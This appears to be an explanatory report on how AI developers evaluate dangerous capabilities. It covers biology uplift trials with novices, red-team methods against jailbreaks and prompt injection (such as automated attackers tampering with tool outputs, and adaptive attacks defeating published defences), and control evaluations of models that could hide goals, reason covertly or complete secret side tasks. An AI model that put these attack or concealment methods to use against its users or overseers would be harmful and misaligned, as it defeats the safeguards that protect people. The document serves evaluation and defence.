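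The choice of a novice also helps explain why Anthropic excluded sophisticated insiders from its security standard in May 2025. In its list of changes, Anthropic explained that the danger at that level came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and that a jailbreak was more likely to cause this than theft. The few employees who could steal the weights therefore made little difference to the risk. This reasoning is sensible for a crowd of novices but would not work for a threshold about skilled teams, since a single team needs only one stolen copy.

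### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

To apply a threshold about novices, a developer needs to know how much a model helps them. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest trial to test this in a physical laboratory. Active Site, the research organisation that ran the trial, recruited 153 people around Boston who had at most two weeks of hands-on experience with the relevant techniques. About four-fifths were undergraduates, and half had a background in biological subjects.

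An independent statistician randomly assigned 77 participants to use AI and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they could attend 39 four-hour sessions. They worked on five tasks that together model building a virus from its genetic sequence, none of which involved handling a dangerous virus. The researchers told participants what to achieve but not how, and had them pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones.

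The AI group could use the newest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety classifiers switched off. Everyone received four hours of training in using AI before random assignment. The staff who assessed the results did not know which group a sample came from.

The main outcome, registered in advance, was completing all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The measured uplift was therefore −1.4 percentage points, a difference of one person. The P value was 0.759, which means that if AI made no difference, a result at least this favourable to AI would occur about 76% of the time.

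The trial had so few successes that it could easily have missed a moderate effect, though its result is decent evidence against a huge one. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. Given the rates they actually saw, they calculate that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

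The AI group did better on other measures. In the cell culture task, which involves keeping cells alive and growing, 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without (P = 0.059). Among people who attended nearly every session, the figures were 79.7% and 62.5% (P = 0.025). The AI group also finished this task about six days sooner. The researchers divided four of the tasks into a total of 22 steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of those steps.

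Hong and colleagues then pooled the tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI makes success at a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62 and an 85.5% probability that the true figure is above 1. This does not prove uplift, because the interval includes no effect and they chose this analysis after the main one turned out to have little statistical power.

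The estimate also applies to a single task, and building a weapon requires many. If three tasks were independent and AI made success at each 1.42 times as likely, it would make completing all three about 2.9 times as likely. But in this trial, the gain for the three core tasks, estimated with the same statistical model, was only 1.32-fold (0.69 to 2.35), perhaps because AI was least useful where participants struggled most. In the cloning task, which involves assembling pieces of DNA, the AI models often produced wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials.

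Participants may also have used AI badly. Forty per cent of the AI group never uploaded a photo to a model, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. But participants who used AI more were not significantly more successful at cell culture, so more use alone doesn't seem to be enough to improve results.

Experts and skilled forecasters had expected a much larger effect, predicting that 12% of participants would complete the core tasks without AI and 27% with it. Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* also reports that they associated a fivefold uplift in a hypothetical future trial with a doubling of the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. They apparently expected much of an advantage in the laboratory not to carry over to a real attack.

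### A study of computer-based tasks

Researchers at Scale AI, a company that supplies data and evaluations for AI, and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, tested models of about the same age and got a very different result. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 biology novices questions and programming problems from eight sets of tests relevant to biosecurity. Ten participants had backgrounds in subjects such as English and philosophy, and alternated between working with and without AI. The other 47 had technical backgrounds and could program, and each worked either only with AI or only without it. Participants had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks.

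With AI, novices' accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%, roughly a 3.4-fold increase. This is a large effect, though novices with AI still got most answers wrong. The reported figure of 4.16 times more accurate (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87) appears to compare odds, since the interval belongs to an odds ratio.

Novices with AI did better than experts without it on three of the four test sets that had expert results. On a test of practical virology problems, for example, the novices scored 27.7% and the experts 22.2%. The experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question and could not consult colleagues, so they might have done better under normal working conditions.

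AI did not help on every test. In a long virology design task, people with AI and people without it had similar scores (53.4% and 58.2%). Zhang and colleagues suggest this was because they had given everyone the key scientific paper, so no one had to search for it. If so, AI helped novices mainly by finding knowledge, and an attacker who already has the right paper would gain less.

On most tests, the best model alone outscored the novices using AI. On one molecular biology test, it scored 49.2%, while novices with AI scored 25.3%. Novices who copied the best model's answers would have done much better, so the uplift depended partly on how far people trusted the model. Nearly 90% of the AI group gave no sign of difficulty getting past the models' safeguards. This is worrying, but it is weaker evidence than a count of the dangerous requests that the models answered.

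### Why the two results differ

| | Laboratory trial | Computer-based study |
|---|---|---|
| Novices | 153 | 57 |
| Task | Physical laboratory work | Questions and programming problems |
| Time | Eight weeks | Up to 13 hours for the longest tasks |
| Outcome | Completing three core tasks | Accuracy |
| Without AI | 6.6% | About 5% |
| With AI | 5.2% | Just over 17% |

The most obvious difference is the task. A model can answer a question by itself, and the novice only has to pass the answer on. In a laboratory, the novice also has to keep samples free of contamination, judge whether cells look healthy and notice when something has gone wrong. Hong and colleagues suggest that people may learn such skills better from a demonstration than from text, which would fit the popularity of YouTube.

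The studies also measured different outcomes. Zhang and colleagues gave credit for each correct answer, whereas participants in the laboratory had to succeed at everything. Suppose a project depends on three independent answers, and AI raises the chance of getting each one right from 5% to 17%. The chance of getting all three right rises 39-fold, from about 0.01% to 0.5%, but the project still fails 99.5% of the time. A small trial of complete projects would probably have no successes in either group, while a test of single answers would show a large uplift.

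The laboratory trial imitates an attacker who works without human help. Active Site blocked email and messaging, and participants could read online forums but not post on them. This isolates the effect of AI, but a real attacker could ask strangers for advice, approach a professor with a cover story or pay a technician. Lapsus$ succeeded largely by buying the access it lacked. An attacker who hires someone with laboratory skills needs the model only for what that person doesn't know.

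The effect of human help on the uplift is hard to predict. A good teacher might make AI unnecessary, while a hired technician might carry out a plan that the novice could not have followed. The trial was also easier in some ways than a real attack, which would require obtaining the materials, setting up a laboratory and getting past the safety classifiers. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate.

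Both studies are also old for this field. Anthropic now treats Mythos 5.1 as able to give people with basic training meaningful help with known weapons, so a null result with mid-2025 models shouldn't reassure anyone about late-2026 models.

### Attack plans on paper

Gupta and colleagues, most of whom work at Amazon or the consultancy Nemesys Insights, ran a larger trial that covered all four kinds of weapon but ended with a written plan. They tested an unreleased model with 527 non-experts. Those in the biological arm had taken at least one relevant college course but had not completed a biology degree. Participants imagined being a lone attacker with $7,500 or, in the nuclear arm, a smuggler with $75,000.

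One group wrote a plan using a search engine. A second group did the same, then revised its plan on a second day using the model. A third used the model from the start. This let the researchers measure how much the model helps someone write a plan from scratch and how much it helps someone improve an existing one. Experts scored the plans without knowing who had used the model.

The researchers required an improvement on the same measure in both comparisons. Each improvement had to be statistically significant and equal at least 10% of the scale, such as 10 points on a 0–100% scale. Only the radiological plans met this standard. Amazon added training to address the problem and updated its filters, and in a retest the model no longer exceeded the thresholds.

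In the comparison for revised plans, the people revising had both the model and four more hours, and nobody revised a plan without the model. Some of their improvement may therefore have come from the extra time. Since both comparisons must agree, the extra time can't produce a false alarm by itself, but it makes the chemical result hard to interpret, because the practical side of those plans improved only on revision.

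Gupta and colleagues also checked whether the plans were likely enough to work. They compared the experts' estimates with the share of past plots in which attackers actually used the weapon:

| Weapon | Estimated chance of delivery, plans written or revised with AI | Share of past plots, used as the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical | 11% | 55% |
| Biological | 7% | 26% |
| Radiological | 23% | 7% |

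Radiological plans got the highest estimate but also had by far the lowest threshold, which the chemical plans would have passed too. Past plots may be a poor basis for the thresholds, since the plotters included people of any skill level, and a weapon that plotters rarely managed to use gets a low threshold whether or not AI makes it easier to use. The check also leaves out the plans that people wrote without the model, so it can't show how much of the estimated chance is due to AI.

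The word "novice" covers different people in these trials. Someone with a biology degree and ten days of laboratory experience fits Anthropic's example of a basic technical background. That person could have joined the Active Site trial but would have had too much education for Amazon's. A developer that used Amazon's result to judge a model against Anthropic's threshold would therefore leave out some of the people the threshold covers.

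### Help compared with what?

Evaluators also have to choose what the attacker would use without the model. The three trials above compared AI with the internet. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), by the AI developer Reflection, describes a November 2026 trial that compared two models instead. Ten novices used Reflection's Beam model to plan the reconstruction of a dangerous virus, and ten used Kimi K3, an existing model. Reflection acknowledges that the trial was too small for statistically significant results and that nobody tested the plans in a laboratory.

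This comparison is useful for deciding whether one more release adds to the danger, because attackers who can already use Kimi K3 aren't limited to a search engine. But it can hide a gradual increase in risk. Suppose each new model raises novices' success rate by 6 percentage points over the previous one, and developers worry only about increases of 10 points or more. After five models, novices' success rate is 30 points higher than it was with the internet alone, though no single increase was large enough to worry a developer.

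Anthropic's novel-weapons threshold avoids this problem by using a fixed baseline, which is what a team would need in a world where the best AI models were those of 2023. But evaluators would have to estimate what such a team could do, because nobody can recruit people who have never used a newer model.

### Do experts gain first?

Some critics think trials with novices study the wrong people. A trained biologist knows what to ask a model and can recognise a bad answer, so experts should get useful help before novices do. If developers wait for novices to succeed in trials, people with partial expertise may already have been benefiting for years.

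The critics also point to past attackers. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese religious group that released nerve gas on the Tokyo subway in 1995, had members with graduate degrees in chemistry and biology. In 2001, letters containing anthrax killed five people in the United States. The FBI concluded that a senior researcher at an army biodefence laboratory had sent them, but he died before he could stand trial.

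The anthrax researcher already had the expertise and access to the material, so a chatbot would probably have added little. His case is a good reason to worry about insiders, but Aum Shinrikyo is a better example of an attacker whom AI could make more dangerous. It had money, laboratories and educated members, yet its attempts at biological attacks caused no known deaths. A model that supplied the missing knowledge might have made a great difference to a group like this, which resembles the team in Anthropic's novel-weapons threshold.

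However, attacks from before AI can't show that novices with AI are harmless. Only people with training then had much chance of making such weapons, so one would expect successful attackers to be trained. The worry is that AI will remove the need for training.

Defenders of the focus on novices reply that novices far outnumber experts. If one person in a million wanted to kill on a huge scale, the United States would have about 300 such people, but probably none among its roughly 200,000 biology PhDs. Intent may not be spread so evenly, and an expert's attempt is more likely to succeed, but the difference in numbers is large enough to matter.

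The reply is a good reason to build safeguards that stop novices, but a weaker reason to test only novices, because a trial with experts could give an early warning about both groups. If a new model solves a problem that has been holding up trained biologists, a developer could strengthen its safeguards before novices learn to use the same ability.

Gupta and colleagues give two reasons for leaving skilled people out. First, they say most safety frameworks are meant to assess whether a model creates new attackers, and experts don't count as new. That is fair for a threshold about novices, but it doesn't help a developer whose framework also covers skilled teams. Second, they say experts' existing ability would inflate the measured effect of AI. This seems mistaken, because if researchers randomly assign experts to work with or without AI, both groups have the same existing ability on average,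 and it cancels out in the comparison.

Existing ability is more likely to make AI's effect look small. An expert who succeeds 40% of the time without AI can't improve by more than a factor of 2.5. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) argues that states and groups with similar resources may gain less in relative terms but more in absolute terms. If AI raises a novice's chance of success from 1% to 3% and a skilled team's from 30% to 40%, the novice's chance triples, but the team gains five times as many percentage points. The paper recommends reporting uplift separately for each level of expertise.

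### Why experts are hard to test

Trials with experts are difficult partly because experts differ so much. Suppose one biologist needs 10 hours for a task and another needs 50, and AI would save each of them 20% of the time. If the faster biologist works without AI and the slower one with it, they take 10 hours and 40 hours, and AI seems to make the task take four times as long. Random assignment evens out such differences only when there are many participants, but experts are scarce and expensive.

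Researchers could instead compare each expert's own performance with and without AI. Every participant would do one task with AI and a different task of similar difficulty without it, and half would start with AI. In the example, both biologists would show the same 20% saving. The tasks would have to be equally hard for people with different specialities, which is not easy to arrange, and an expert might learn something from AI in the first task that helps in the second.

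The controlled trials with experts that Gupta and colleagues list are from 2024. OpenAI tested GPT-4 with 50 experts and 50 students and found at most a mild uplift, which was not significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. Anthropic found no significant uplift in a trial of Claude 3 with 30 experts. Both models are now far behind the best ones, so these results give little information about what experts could do with today's models.

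Newer evidence about experts comes mostly from having them examine a model or grade other people's work. For Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic used expert red-teaming and two uplift trials, one on virology protocols and one on a catastrophic scenario. *CB Threat Models*, a summary of the results, reports that no participant in the scenario trial produced a plan that graders considered both highly uplifted by the model and credible to carry out. It also reports that the model tended to overcomplicate plans and was poor at telling workable approaches from unworkable ones.

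Such judgements are relevant to whether a model can replace a rare specialist, but they don't measure how much faster or more often a skilled team would succeed with the model's help. They can also depend on very few people. Outside reviewers agreed that Mythos 5.1 probably had not crossed the novel-weapons threshold, but they noted that the evidence may have come from fewer than ten experts, with only three giving feedback on chemical weapons.

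## How red teams imitate attackers when they test safeguards

Uplift trials measure how much a model helps people who can use it fairly freely, while safeguard tests check whether an attacker could get that help. For an AI agent that reads email and web pages, safeguard tests can also check whether an outsider could make the agent act against its user.

Before a red team can imitate an attacker class such as "novices with two weeks to spare", someone has to decide what the testers know about the defence, how skilled they are, how much time and how many tries they get, which tools they may use, what they learn after each try, and what counts as success. Any of these decisions can make the same defence look better or worse.

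Developers sometimes leave these decisions open. In May 2025, Anthropic's deployment standard for its ASL-3 protections required red-teaming to show that attackers with "realistic access levels and resources" were highly unlikely to get seriously dangerous help consistently. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) quotes the standard in full, including a footnote that leaves open the number of hours, the level of access and the pass mark. Anthropic explained that a sensible pass mark depends on factors such as how well it monitors use and how quickly it can respond to a jailbreak. That is reasonable, but two very different exercises could both meet the requirement.

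### Knowledge and feedback

Testers who know less about a defence than real attackers do will make it look too strong. People who work in computer security conventionally assume that the attacker knows how the system works, a practice usually traced to Auguste Kerckhoffs in 1883. The assumption is cautious but practical, because a developer can replace a stolen password in a minute but can't easily replace the whole design of a filter after a former employee describes it online.

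Testers can also know too much if they have the model's weights and customers see only its answers, because they may find weaknesses that no customer could exploit. However, Wang, Knight and colleagues (2025), in *A Red Teaming Roadmap Towards System-Level Safety*, point out that a test that provides the weights but forbids retraining makes the defence look too strong, since someone who stole the weights could usually break the safeguards by retraining the model a little.

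Red-team results also depend on which version of the model is tested, as Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) explain in *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems*. Testers who get an early version without safeguards can learn what the model can do, but not how safe the finished product will be. Even a nearly finished version may lack the monitoring and enforcement that customers will face, and in that case the defence looks weaker than it will be. Testing the released product avoids this, but by then the public has access too.

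Feedback is what an attacker learns from a failed attempt. An attacker who sees only a refusal has to guess what went wrong, whereas one who sees a filter's numerical score can tell whether the last change helped. Testers will underestimate a defence if they see a score that real attackers never see, and overestimate it if they are prevented from practising on a product that anyone can buy.

OpenAI's experiments suggest that feedback can make attacks much more successful. In *GPT-Red*, researchers had GPT-5.5 attack an AI agent in scenarios from a 2025 public competition. When GPT-5.5 had to write a single attack without practising, it did about as well as the human competitors. It did much better when it could try attacks on the target and revise them. In another experiment, an attacking model that learned from each try succeeded more often than one that made the same number of independent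 tries. A limit of 50 tries is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what the attacker learns from each one.

### Tries and time

A test that allows too few tries makes a defence look too strong, though allowing unlimited tries can make it look too weak. Wang and colleagues argue that realistic tests of a hosted model should limit the number of queries, because a company can ban a user who keeps sending suspicious requests. This is a good argument if the attacker has to practise on the company's own service, but some attackers could open new accounts or practise on a copy. For example, GPT-Red refined its attacks in a simulation before using them on an AI agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office. It achieved all three of its goals, including getting an expensive item priced at 50 cents. A query limit based on bans should therefore count only the tries that the defender could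 notice.

Time limits have a similar effect. A team that stops after two days can't represent the novice in Clymer and colleagues' safety case, who spends more than two weeks on the attempt. Many tests also allow only one message per conversation, but according to Wang and colleagues, models trained to resist single-message attacks remain highly vulnerable to attacks spread over several messages.

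But time can also help the defender. Anthropic aims to strengthen its filters within days to weeks of discovering a jailbreak. If a red team spends two months attacking an unchanging version, some of its later successes might not have worked against the real service. This difference matters less if the attacker can get everything they need on the first day.

### Skill and tools

A company that hires professional jailbreakers to estimate what novices can do will probably overestimate the danger from each novice. It may not overestimate the danger from novices as a group, because one skilled person can publish a jailbreak that thousands of others copy. Using amateurs to estimate what professionals can do is a worse mistake, because amateurs' failure to get past a filter is very little evidence that professionals would fail too.

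Getting past a filter and understanding the harmful subject are different skills. A professional jailbreaker may get a long answer about virology without noticing that it is wrong, and a virologist who would notice the mistake might never get past the filter. If the assumed attacker is a team with both skills, the red team needs both too.

A red team's choice between human testers and automated attacks can go out of date quickly. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, October 2025) reported that expert humans routinely outperformed automated attacks on language models. In July 2026, OpenAI reported in its announcement of *GPT-Red* that the automated program succeeded in 84% of scenarios against GPT-5.1, compared with 13% for human testers.

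Part of that gap probably arose because GPT-Red could practise on the target and often saw how likely the target had been to choose each word, which ordinary attackers rarely see. Even so, an all-human red team may now understate what an attacker with good software can do. A red team that uses only standard attack software, without adjusting it to the defence, has the same problem.

### What counts as success

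Anthropic's ASL-3 tests focused on universal jailbreaks, which are methods that reliably get past a model's safeguards. The company reasoned that making a weapon takes a long time and many exchanges with the model, so a person who gets one forbidden answer gains little. It also gave less weight to jailbreaks that make the model much less capable, because poor answers are unlikely to help an attacker.

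This definition of success is sensible for a novice who needs help at every step, but it would overstate the defence's strength against a specialist who needs only three missing facts. Counting a single forbidden answer as success would make the defence look too weak against the novice.

People also disagree about whether a particular result meets the definition. In June 2026, shortly after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a hacker claimed to have jailbroken it, and Anthropic replied that this wasn't a real jailbreak, according to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*. Such disputes are much easier to settle if the developer published a definition of success before the attack.

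The requests themselves may not be harmful, and a model that answers harmless ones gets a bad score for behaving properly. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, examined 160 requests treated as harmful in a well-known comparison of jailbreaks. One asked how paid subscriptions to adult websites work. They judged that answering would clearly violate OpenAI's policy for one of the ten requests about political activities, might violate it for seven, and would be fine for two.

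### Why success rates often can't be compared

Red teams usually summarise their results as an attack success rate. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that this is usually the share of goals the attacker achieved, such as the share of forbidden requests that the model answered, and not, as the name suggests, the share of attacks that worked. Researchers differ in how many tries they allow for each goal.

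Suppose each try against a defence has a 2% chance of success, independent of the others. If p is the chance of success per try and K is the number of tries, the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)^K

With one try, the attacker succeeds 2% of the time. With 10 tries this rises to about 18%, and with 100 tries to about 87%. Two teams could therefore correctly report 2% and 87% for the same defence.

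Suppose attackers have a 30% chance of breaking a rival defence within 100 independent tries. That is only about 0.36% per try, so the rival is more than five times as good as a defence that fails 2% of the time per try, even though 30% looks 15 times as bad as 2%.

Published comparisons of jailbreaks have made the mistake of giving one method more attempts than another. Chouldechova and colleagues discuss a paper that reported an 89% success rate for its new jailbreak and 31% for an older one. The new method's result for each request was based on the most promising of 392 responses, while the older method's was based on a single final response. If each response had even a 1% chance of being harmful, at least one of the 392 would be harmful 98% of the time. Chouldechova and colleagues liken this to testing a new drug by comparing two-year survival in one group with three-year survival in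 the other.

They also tested how much extra tries alone could achieve. They gave an older model, Llama 2, the 160 requests without any jailbreak and collected 50 responses to each. For 83% of the requests, at least one response counted as a success. The best of 17 jailbreak methods in the earlier comparison had scored 88% on that model. The two figures aren't exactly comparable because they came from different judges, the people or programs that decide whether a response counts as a success. Still, much of the success that seemed to come from sophisticated methods may have come from repeated tries.

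The formula only works if tries are independent and equally likely to succeed, and real ones often aren't. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that strong attacks on that model succeeded 4.7% of the time on one try, 33.6% within ten and 63% within 100. Independent tries would have given about 38% within ten and 99% within 100. One likely reason for the gap is that some goals are much harder than others. If attacks always succeeded on 2 goals out of 100 and never on the other 98, the success rate would be 2% after one try and still 2% after 100. A developer therefore has to measure a patient attacker's success rate and can't calculate it from the rate for a single try.

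An attack's success rate can also depend heavily on what the AI system is doing, which a single figure for a model would hide. VentureBeat reported that attacks on Claude Opus 4.6 failed on all 200 tries in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a graphical interface, they succeeded 17.8% of the time on the first try and 78.6% by the 200th. With extra safeguards, the rate by the 200th try was 57.1%.

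Finally, judges make mistakes. If a is the true success rate, T is the share of real successes that the judge recognises, and F is the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes, the average measured rate is

T · a + F · (1 − a)

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example of two systems that both have a true success rate of 50%. The judge is right 80% of the time on each, but the measured success rates are 46% and 60% because it makes different errors on the two systems. It recognises 76% of real successes and wrongly counts 16% of failures as successes for the first system, compared with 90% and 30% for the second.

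Such errors matter even more for strong defences. Suppose attacks succeed once in 1,000 tries, and the judge recognises 90% of successes but also counts 2% of failures as successes. The measured rate is then about 2.1%, and roughly 96% of the reported successes are mistakes. If the developer improved the defence so that attacks succeeded a tenth as often, the measured rate would barely change.

Chouldechova and colleagues conclude that two success rates can be compared if they estimate comparable quantities and measure them accurately. They recommend specifying a threat model that includes a definition of success, a distribution of the attacker's goals and the conditions of the attack. A team that leaves these out hasn't fully specified what its success rate measures.

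### The attacker that GPT-Red imitates

OpenAI gives an unusually clear description of GPT-Red, the attacker in its tests. It trained GPT-Red, mostly in prompt injection, alongside the models GPT-Red was attacking, so both sides kept improving. GPT-Red earned a reward when an attack worked, unless the attack broke the rules, for example by changing something a realistic attacker couldn't reach.

GPT-Red may change only one tool response or a few files, such as a search result, the body of an email or some downloaded market reports, usually at a place chosen in advance. It can't change the files that hold a user's standing instructions to the agent. It usually sees the user's latest message and the original text it will alter.

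These settings give GPT-Red an advantage over many real attackers because it can tailor its attack to the request an AI agent receives. A person who hides instructions on a public web page usually doesn't know what the next visitor will ask an agent to do. The competition-style tests also left out protections outside the model, so *GPT-Red* warns that their success rates are higher than real attackers would achieve.

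Other attackers are missing:

- someone who controls several websites and makes them support the same false story
- an employee, or a thief with an employee's password, who can edit the agent's standing instructions
- a hacker who exploits a flaw in the software behind a tool instead of changing what the tool returns

GPT-Red also had less training in long conversations, attacks through images and attempts to get forbidden answers from a chatbot. OpenAI acknowledges that people may think of scenarios or kinds of attack that GPT-Red would not, and it still uses human testers. A developer worried mainly about dishonest employees would learn little from GPT-Red's results, even if they were good.

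OpenAI used GPT-Red to train GPT-5.6 and then tested that model in several ways:

| Attack on GPT-5.6 | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Reusing attacks that people wrote for a 2025 competition | 0% |
| GPT-Red's direct prompt injections, against the version called Sol | 0.05% |
| GPT-Red writing new attacks for the competition's scenarios | Under 4% |
| Attacks and types of task that OpenAI kept out of training | From 11% to just under half |

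The first row originally included one success, but a person checked it and found a grading error. The last row includes attacks that OpenAI selected because they had worked especially well on another model, so a higher rate is unsurprising. All four results are informative, but someone who saw only one could get a very different impression of GPT-5.6 depending on which one it was.

### Fixed attacks and adaptive ones

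The easiest way to test a defence is to run a fixed list of old attacks against it. This imitates an attacker who copies what worked on other systems and gives up if it fails. In an adaptive attack, the attacker designs or revises the method to beat the particular defence. Researchers have repeatedly found that defences do much worse against adaptive attacks than against fixed ones.

The best-known early cases involved image classifiers, programs that label pictures. An attacker can sometimes make one mislabel a picture by changing it too slightly for a person to notice. In 2018, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner re-examined nine defences against this that a leading conference had recently accepted. They completely defeated six and partly defeated a seventh. In 2020, Tramèr and colleagues re-examined 13 more defences and defeated all of them. The original researchers had tried to test these defences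 against adaptive attacks, but they may have missed the weaknesses because people who have just built a defence are badly placed to imagine how it fails.

Nasr and colleagues, whose team included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, did the same for language models in 2025. They attacked 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. The original papers had reported attack success rates near zero for most of the defences, but adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. Against two of the defences, a standard set of fixed attacks had succeeded as little as 1% of the time, while an adaptive attack succeeded more than 95% of the time.

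They also held an online competition with more than 500 participants, who succeeded in every scenario they attacked. They found 265 successful attacks against one of those two defences and 178 against the other. These totals don't show which defence was better, since that also depends on how many attempts failed.

Nasr and colleagues followed each original paper's test procedure and checked the successful attacks by hand, so the increase probably did not come from easier goals or bad grading. But they gave the attacker a lot of computing power because they wanted to know whether each defence could be beaten, not how many resources that would take. The results are therefore strong evidence against a claim that a defence is secure in general, but weaker evidence about what a novice could do with a laptop and a few hours.

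The totals also don't show what share of all defences would fail, because Tramèr and colleagues chose theirs partly to teach other researchers about adaptive attacks, and Nasr and colleagues chose theirs to cover a wide range of methods. Still, if fixed attacks almost never succeed against a defence, that is poor evidence that it would stop an attacker willing to adapt.

Newer models resist prompt injection much better than those in the 2025 tests. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, attacks on Claude Opus 5 succeeded in none of 129 browser scenarios. In a separate general test, they succeeded 2.0% of the time after 15 attempts, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8.

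Even with a result of zero, the true rate could be as high as about 2.3% (with 95% confidence) if the 129 scenarios were a random sample of those that matter. The scenarios also can't represent an attack that nobody included. Willison (2026) makes this point about a public challenge in which 6,000 prompt injection attempts failed. He thinks training has made such attacks much harder, but notes that the failures don't guarantee safety from someone with a more sophisticated approach. By the same calculation, 6,000 failures would limit the success rate to about 0.05% per attempt, but only for attackers like those who took part.

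### When the imagined attacker is too sophisticated

A red team that assumes a very sophisticated attacker may overestimate how strong a defence is. Its time is limited, and if it spends that time on elaborate attacks, it may never try simple ones that would have worked. The assumption can still seem safer, because a defence that stops an expert should also stop an amateur.

*Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025), by Microsoft's AI red team, reports that simple attacks often work as well as sophisticated ones. Academic researchers had developed attacks that required detailed access to a model and complicated calculations, but real attackers could often succeed by typing ordinary text. In one product, the Microsoft team found a security hole caused by an outdated video-processing component, which a team testing only the AI model would have missed.

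This lesson comes from experience rather than a controlled comparison, so it doesn't establish how often a simple attack is enough. It is consistent with Nasr and colleagues because an attack can be both simple and adaptive, as when a person reads a refusal and rewords the request.

Microsoft's red team also imitates ordinary users who cause a failure by accident. Ahmad and colleagues report that GPT-4o sometimes unintentionally imitated the user's voice during testing of its voice feature. This can happen without an attack, and testers focused on defeating the system's safeguards could easily miss it.

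The game of Go provides an example of the same error. Programs have beaten the best human players since 2016, and developers had improved them mostly through play against strong opponents, especially themselves. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained a program specifically to beat KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs. The new program won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at a superhuman setting, even though human amateurs could easily beat the new program. One of the researchers, Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur player, then learned its approach and won 14 of 15 games against KataGo without help from a computer.

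KataGo's developers had good reason to think it could beat an amateur, and against normal play it could. They had ranked opponents by how well they played Go, but the program that beat KataGo relied on a different skill, much like the bank clerk who could issue an extra card without knowing how to break a code.

The amateur relied on a method that researchers had found by training an attacking program against a copy of KataGo, which took expertise and computing power. After that, a person could use the method unaided. Smart card evaluators would score the discovery and the use of this attack separately, and a red team could do something similar. After finding a jailbreak, it could give the instructions to less skilled people, under controlled conditions, and measure how many can repeat it.

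KataGo's developers responded by training it on positions like those in which it had lost. In 2024, several of the same researchers tested this defence, repeated training against new attackers, and a different program design. Some of the defences stopped attacks researchers already knew about, but none withstood newly trained attackers. Go has fixed rules and an undisputed winner, so a Go program should be easier to defend than a chatbot that has to answer questions about anything.

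## How control evaluations set the abilities of the AI they treat as an attacker

A red team that imitates criminals has to guess what they can do, whereas evaluators can test an AI attacker directly. In control evaluations, evaluators usually assume that the model is deliberately hostile, but they still have to decide how capable to assume it is. They can treat it as being as capable as its test scores suggest, or as more capable in case the tests missed something.

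Suppose a model completes 10% of the long tasks in a test. Evaluators may conclude from this score that a long sabotage plan would almost always fail, and let the model work with little supervision. But if they think better tools could raise the score to 60%, they would supervise it much more closely.

### The limits Anthropic assumed for Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic's sabotage risk reports do some of both. The company's policy required it to explain how it was handling the risk of misaligned models once a model crossed a capability threshold for AI research. In February 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed this threshold, but said that confidently ruling out a crossing was getting harder and more subjective. So it wrote a report anyway, in effect allowing for the possibility that its judgement was wrong. Anthropic (2025) had already tried the format in a pilot report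 on Claude Opus 4.

However, the argument in Anthropic's February *Sabotage Risk Report* relies on limits to what the model can do. The report defines sabotage as a model using its access within an organisation to tamper with systems or decisions in a way that raises the risk of a later catastrophe. It excludes threats in which people's deliberate harmful actions play a central role. Anthropic argues that Opus 4.6 very probably has no dangerous goals that it pursues consistently, and that it could not hide such goals or carry out an ambitious plan if it did.

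METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, checked this argument with access to unpublished material. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) objects to the evidence for each of the assumed limits:

| What Opus 4.6 supposedly could not do | Anthropic's evidence | METR's objection |
|---|---|---|
| Hide a goal across many tests | It made careless errors, such as deleting files by accident, and usually failed at secret side tasks | Stronger elicitation, such as extra training, might have produced better results |
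| Reason at length without showing it | Its maths results did not suffer when a paraphrase replaced its written reasoning | Maths is probably not where hidden reasoning helps most |
| Carry out long, complex plans | None of 16 employees thought that it could replace a junior researcher within three months | A small survey would not reliably reveal new abilities |

The survey is weaker evidence than it seems. Three of the 16 employees initially said such a replacement was likely and two said it was already possible, but all five changed their answers after Anthropic followed up with them. METR was unsure how much the follow-up had pressured them.

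METR also questioned an assumption about access. Anthropic expected that Opus 4.6 would not get more permissions than a single human insider without further safeguards. METR mostly agreed, but noted that even with the same permissions, the model probably has far more places to look for weaknesses than any one employee.

Despite these objections, METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low but not negligible. METR was more confident in this conclusion because the public had already used Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident. A developer does not have that evidence when it decides whether to release a model.

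### What happens if elicitation was weak

In the side-task test, Anthropic told Opus 4.6 to complete a second task while appearing to work only on the first. The model succeeded 18% of the time. Anthropic concluded that it would almost certainly catch a model with this level of ability if the model had a real hidden goal.

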